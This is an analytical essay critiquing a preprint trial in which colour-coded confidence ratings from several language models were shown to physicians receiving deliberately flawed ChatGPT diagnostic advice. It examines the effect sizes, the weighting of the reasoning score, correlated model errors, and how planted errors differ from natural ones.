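The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 1.4 to 13.9 points (p = 0.016), so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Qazi and colleagues registered a target of 50 physicians but enrolled 72, which is harmless unless early results influenced the decision to keep enrolling.

The registered aim was to improve performance when the advice was flawed. However, the preprint's abstract doesn't give the ratings or colours that physicians saw, and it reports only one overall difference, without separate results for flawed and sound advice. Very different effects can produce the same overall difference. The table shows three invented examples, in percentage points.

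| Where the warning has its effect | Flawed advice | Sound advice | Average if half the advice is wrong | Average if a tenth is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on flawed advice | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| Equally on both | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| Helps with flawed advice, harms with sound | +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −2.5 |

A warning can also make physicians reject correct advice, so the danger shown in the last row is realistic. With the effects in that row, a warning lowers the average score whenever the model is wrong less than about 20% of the time.

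A red light is also a more reliable sign of an error when errors are more common. If a red light appears on 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, then 90% of red lights mark wrong recommendations when half of all recommendations are wrong, but only 50% do when a tenth are wrong.

It may not even have mattered whether the ratings matched the errors. Coloured lights might make physicians more careful whatever they indicate, as randomly placed hedges seemed to do for Kim and colleagues' lay participants. The physicians were also supervised during the trial, and a red light in a test strongly suggests that the advice is deliberately wrong. A third group that saw the same colours assigned to the vignettes at random would show whether the match made a difference.

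ClinicalTrials.Veeva's record presents the benchmark figure as a reminder that ChatGPT is fallible, and it may have worked that way. But the advice in the trial was right only half the time, so any figure above 50% overstated its reliability. The figure could have reduced the benefit of the ratings, added to it, or produced all of it by making physicians less willing to open the panel in later cases.

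The researchers could have separated the effects of the figure and the rating by using four groups: one shown neither, one shown only the figure, one shown only the rating, and one shown both. If neither one changes the other's effect, this design with 72 physicians would estimate each effect about as precisely as the actual trial estimated the combined effect.

### How much of the score is the diagnosis?

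Physicians in the second trial could earn a higher reasoning score without making fewer wrong diagnoses, because the score also counted other parts of their answers. According to the record on Syfrah (2026), they earned 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis or nine for a reasonable one. They also earned one point for each plausible diagnosis on a list of three, one for each correct finding for or against a diagnosis, and up to one for each of three next steps.

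If a physician gives one finding for and one against each of her three diagnoses, the maximum score is 30 points, and the top diagnosis accounts for 60% of it. This makes the score more relevant to adopted errors than the version the team first planned. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) lists only two points for the top diagnosis in the first trial, or about 9% of the total on the same assumption. The registry record already listed the new weights while the trial was recruiting.

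Because the top diagnosis carried 60% of the weight, the nudge's entire effect could have come from better top diagnoses, with their average score rising by about 13 points. Physicians could also have made the same top diagnoses and scored 19 points higher on everything else. A red light might well encourage a doctor to write down more evidence against a diagnosis she still accepts, which would earn her points.

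The first possibility is probably closer to the truth. By the same calculation, the top diagnosis accounts for about three-quarters of the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores in the first trial. But that trial changed the advice itself, while the second changed only the warning. The researchers registered top-diagnosis accuracy as a separate outcome, and its result for the three flawed vignettes would be much more informative about overreliance than the 7.6 points.

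### Why another model might notice an error

When a model misreads a case, the same error may affect its stated confidence or its hedging. If GPT-5.1 overlooks the difference in blood pressure between the patient's arms and diagnoses a heart attack, it is unlikely to express doubt. A model from another company, trained differently, may give more weight to the arm pressures and rate the heart attack diagnosis at 40%, even if GPT-5.1 rated it at 95%.

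This works only as far as the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models has a 70% chance of giving a wrong diagnosis a clearly low rating. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that none of them does so is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. Now suppose that all the models share a fifth of the errors, perhaps because the textbooks and websites in their training data describe a disease in the same misleading way. The chance that none gives a low rating becomes:

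0.20 + (0.80 × 0.027) = 0.22

Adding more models as raters would barely help, because the 20% of errors that all models share would remain. These are likely to include rare diseases that look like common ones, such as a torn aorta that resembles a heart attack. Doctors often miss the same cases, so the warning could fail when a physician is least able to notice the error. Agreement among the models might even reassure her, though the registered design kept standard cautions on the screen alongside a green light.

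Averaging may not correct overconfidence. The registered plan averaged ratings from three models to reduce the miscalibration of any single one, which makes sense if some are too confident and others not confident enough. But in Manoranjan and colleagues' test, all nine models gave nearly all their leading diagnoses one of the top two ratings. Models might be stricter with another model's answer than with their own, but if all three ratings are too high, their average will be too.

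The raters' instructions could also affect the ratings. A model that reads ChatGPT's argument before judging the diagnosis might rate it highly because the argument is fluent, as a person might. A safer procedure would have each model diagnose the patient first and then compare its answer with the advice. The system could also show the physician the competing diagnosis, which a rating alone does not.

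### Planted errors and natural ones

The planted errors probably made the raters' task easier than it would be in a clinic. In the first trial, GPT-4o's unmodified advice contained no errors on any of the six vignettes. If the second trial's vignettes were similar, the newer models that rated the advice could probably diagnose the cases correctly too. A planted error would then conflict with the diagnosis each model would have given.

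This applies especially to GPT-5.1. In the trial, it rated recommendations containing deliberately introduced errors. In ordinary use, it would rate its own mistakes, which come from cases it found hard or misread. The other two models would also face harder cases on average, because a natural error occurs only where at least one leading model has failed.

Planted errors could be harder to catch than a model's own mistakes because researchers can make them subtle, whereas a model's own mistake may include an obvious contradiction. But for a panel of models, it matters more whether the raters share the error, and they are much less likely to share a planted one.

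Researchers could check this without recruiting physicians. They could mix several hundred cases that ChatGPT diagnosed wrongly on its own with cases it diagnosed correctly, and measure how well the average rating separates the two. If the area under the ROC curve is high for planted errors but close to 0.5 for ChatGPT's own errors, the Lahore trial provides little evidence about clinical use. If it is high for both, a larger trial with a realistic share of wrong advice would be worth running.
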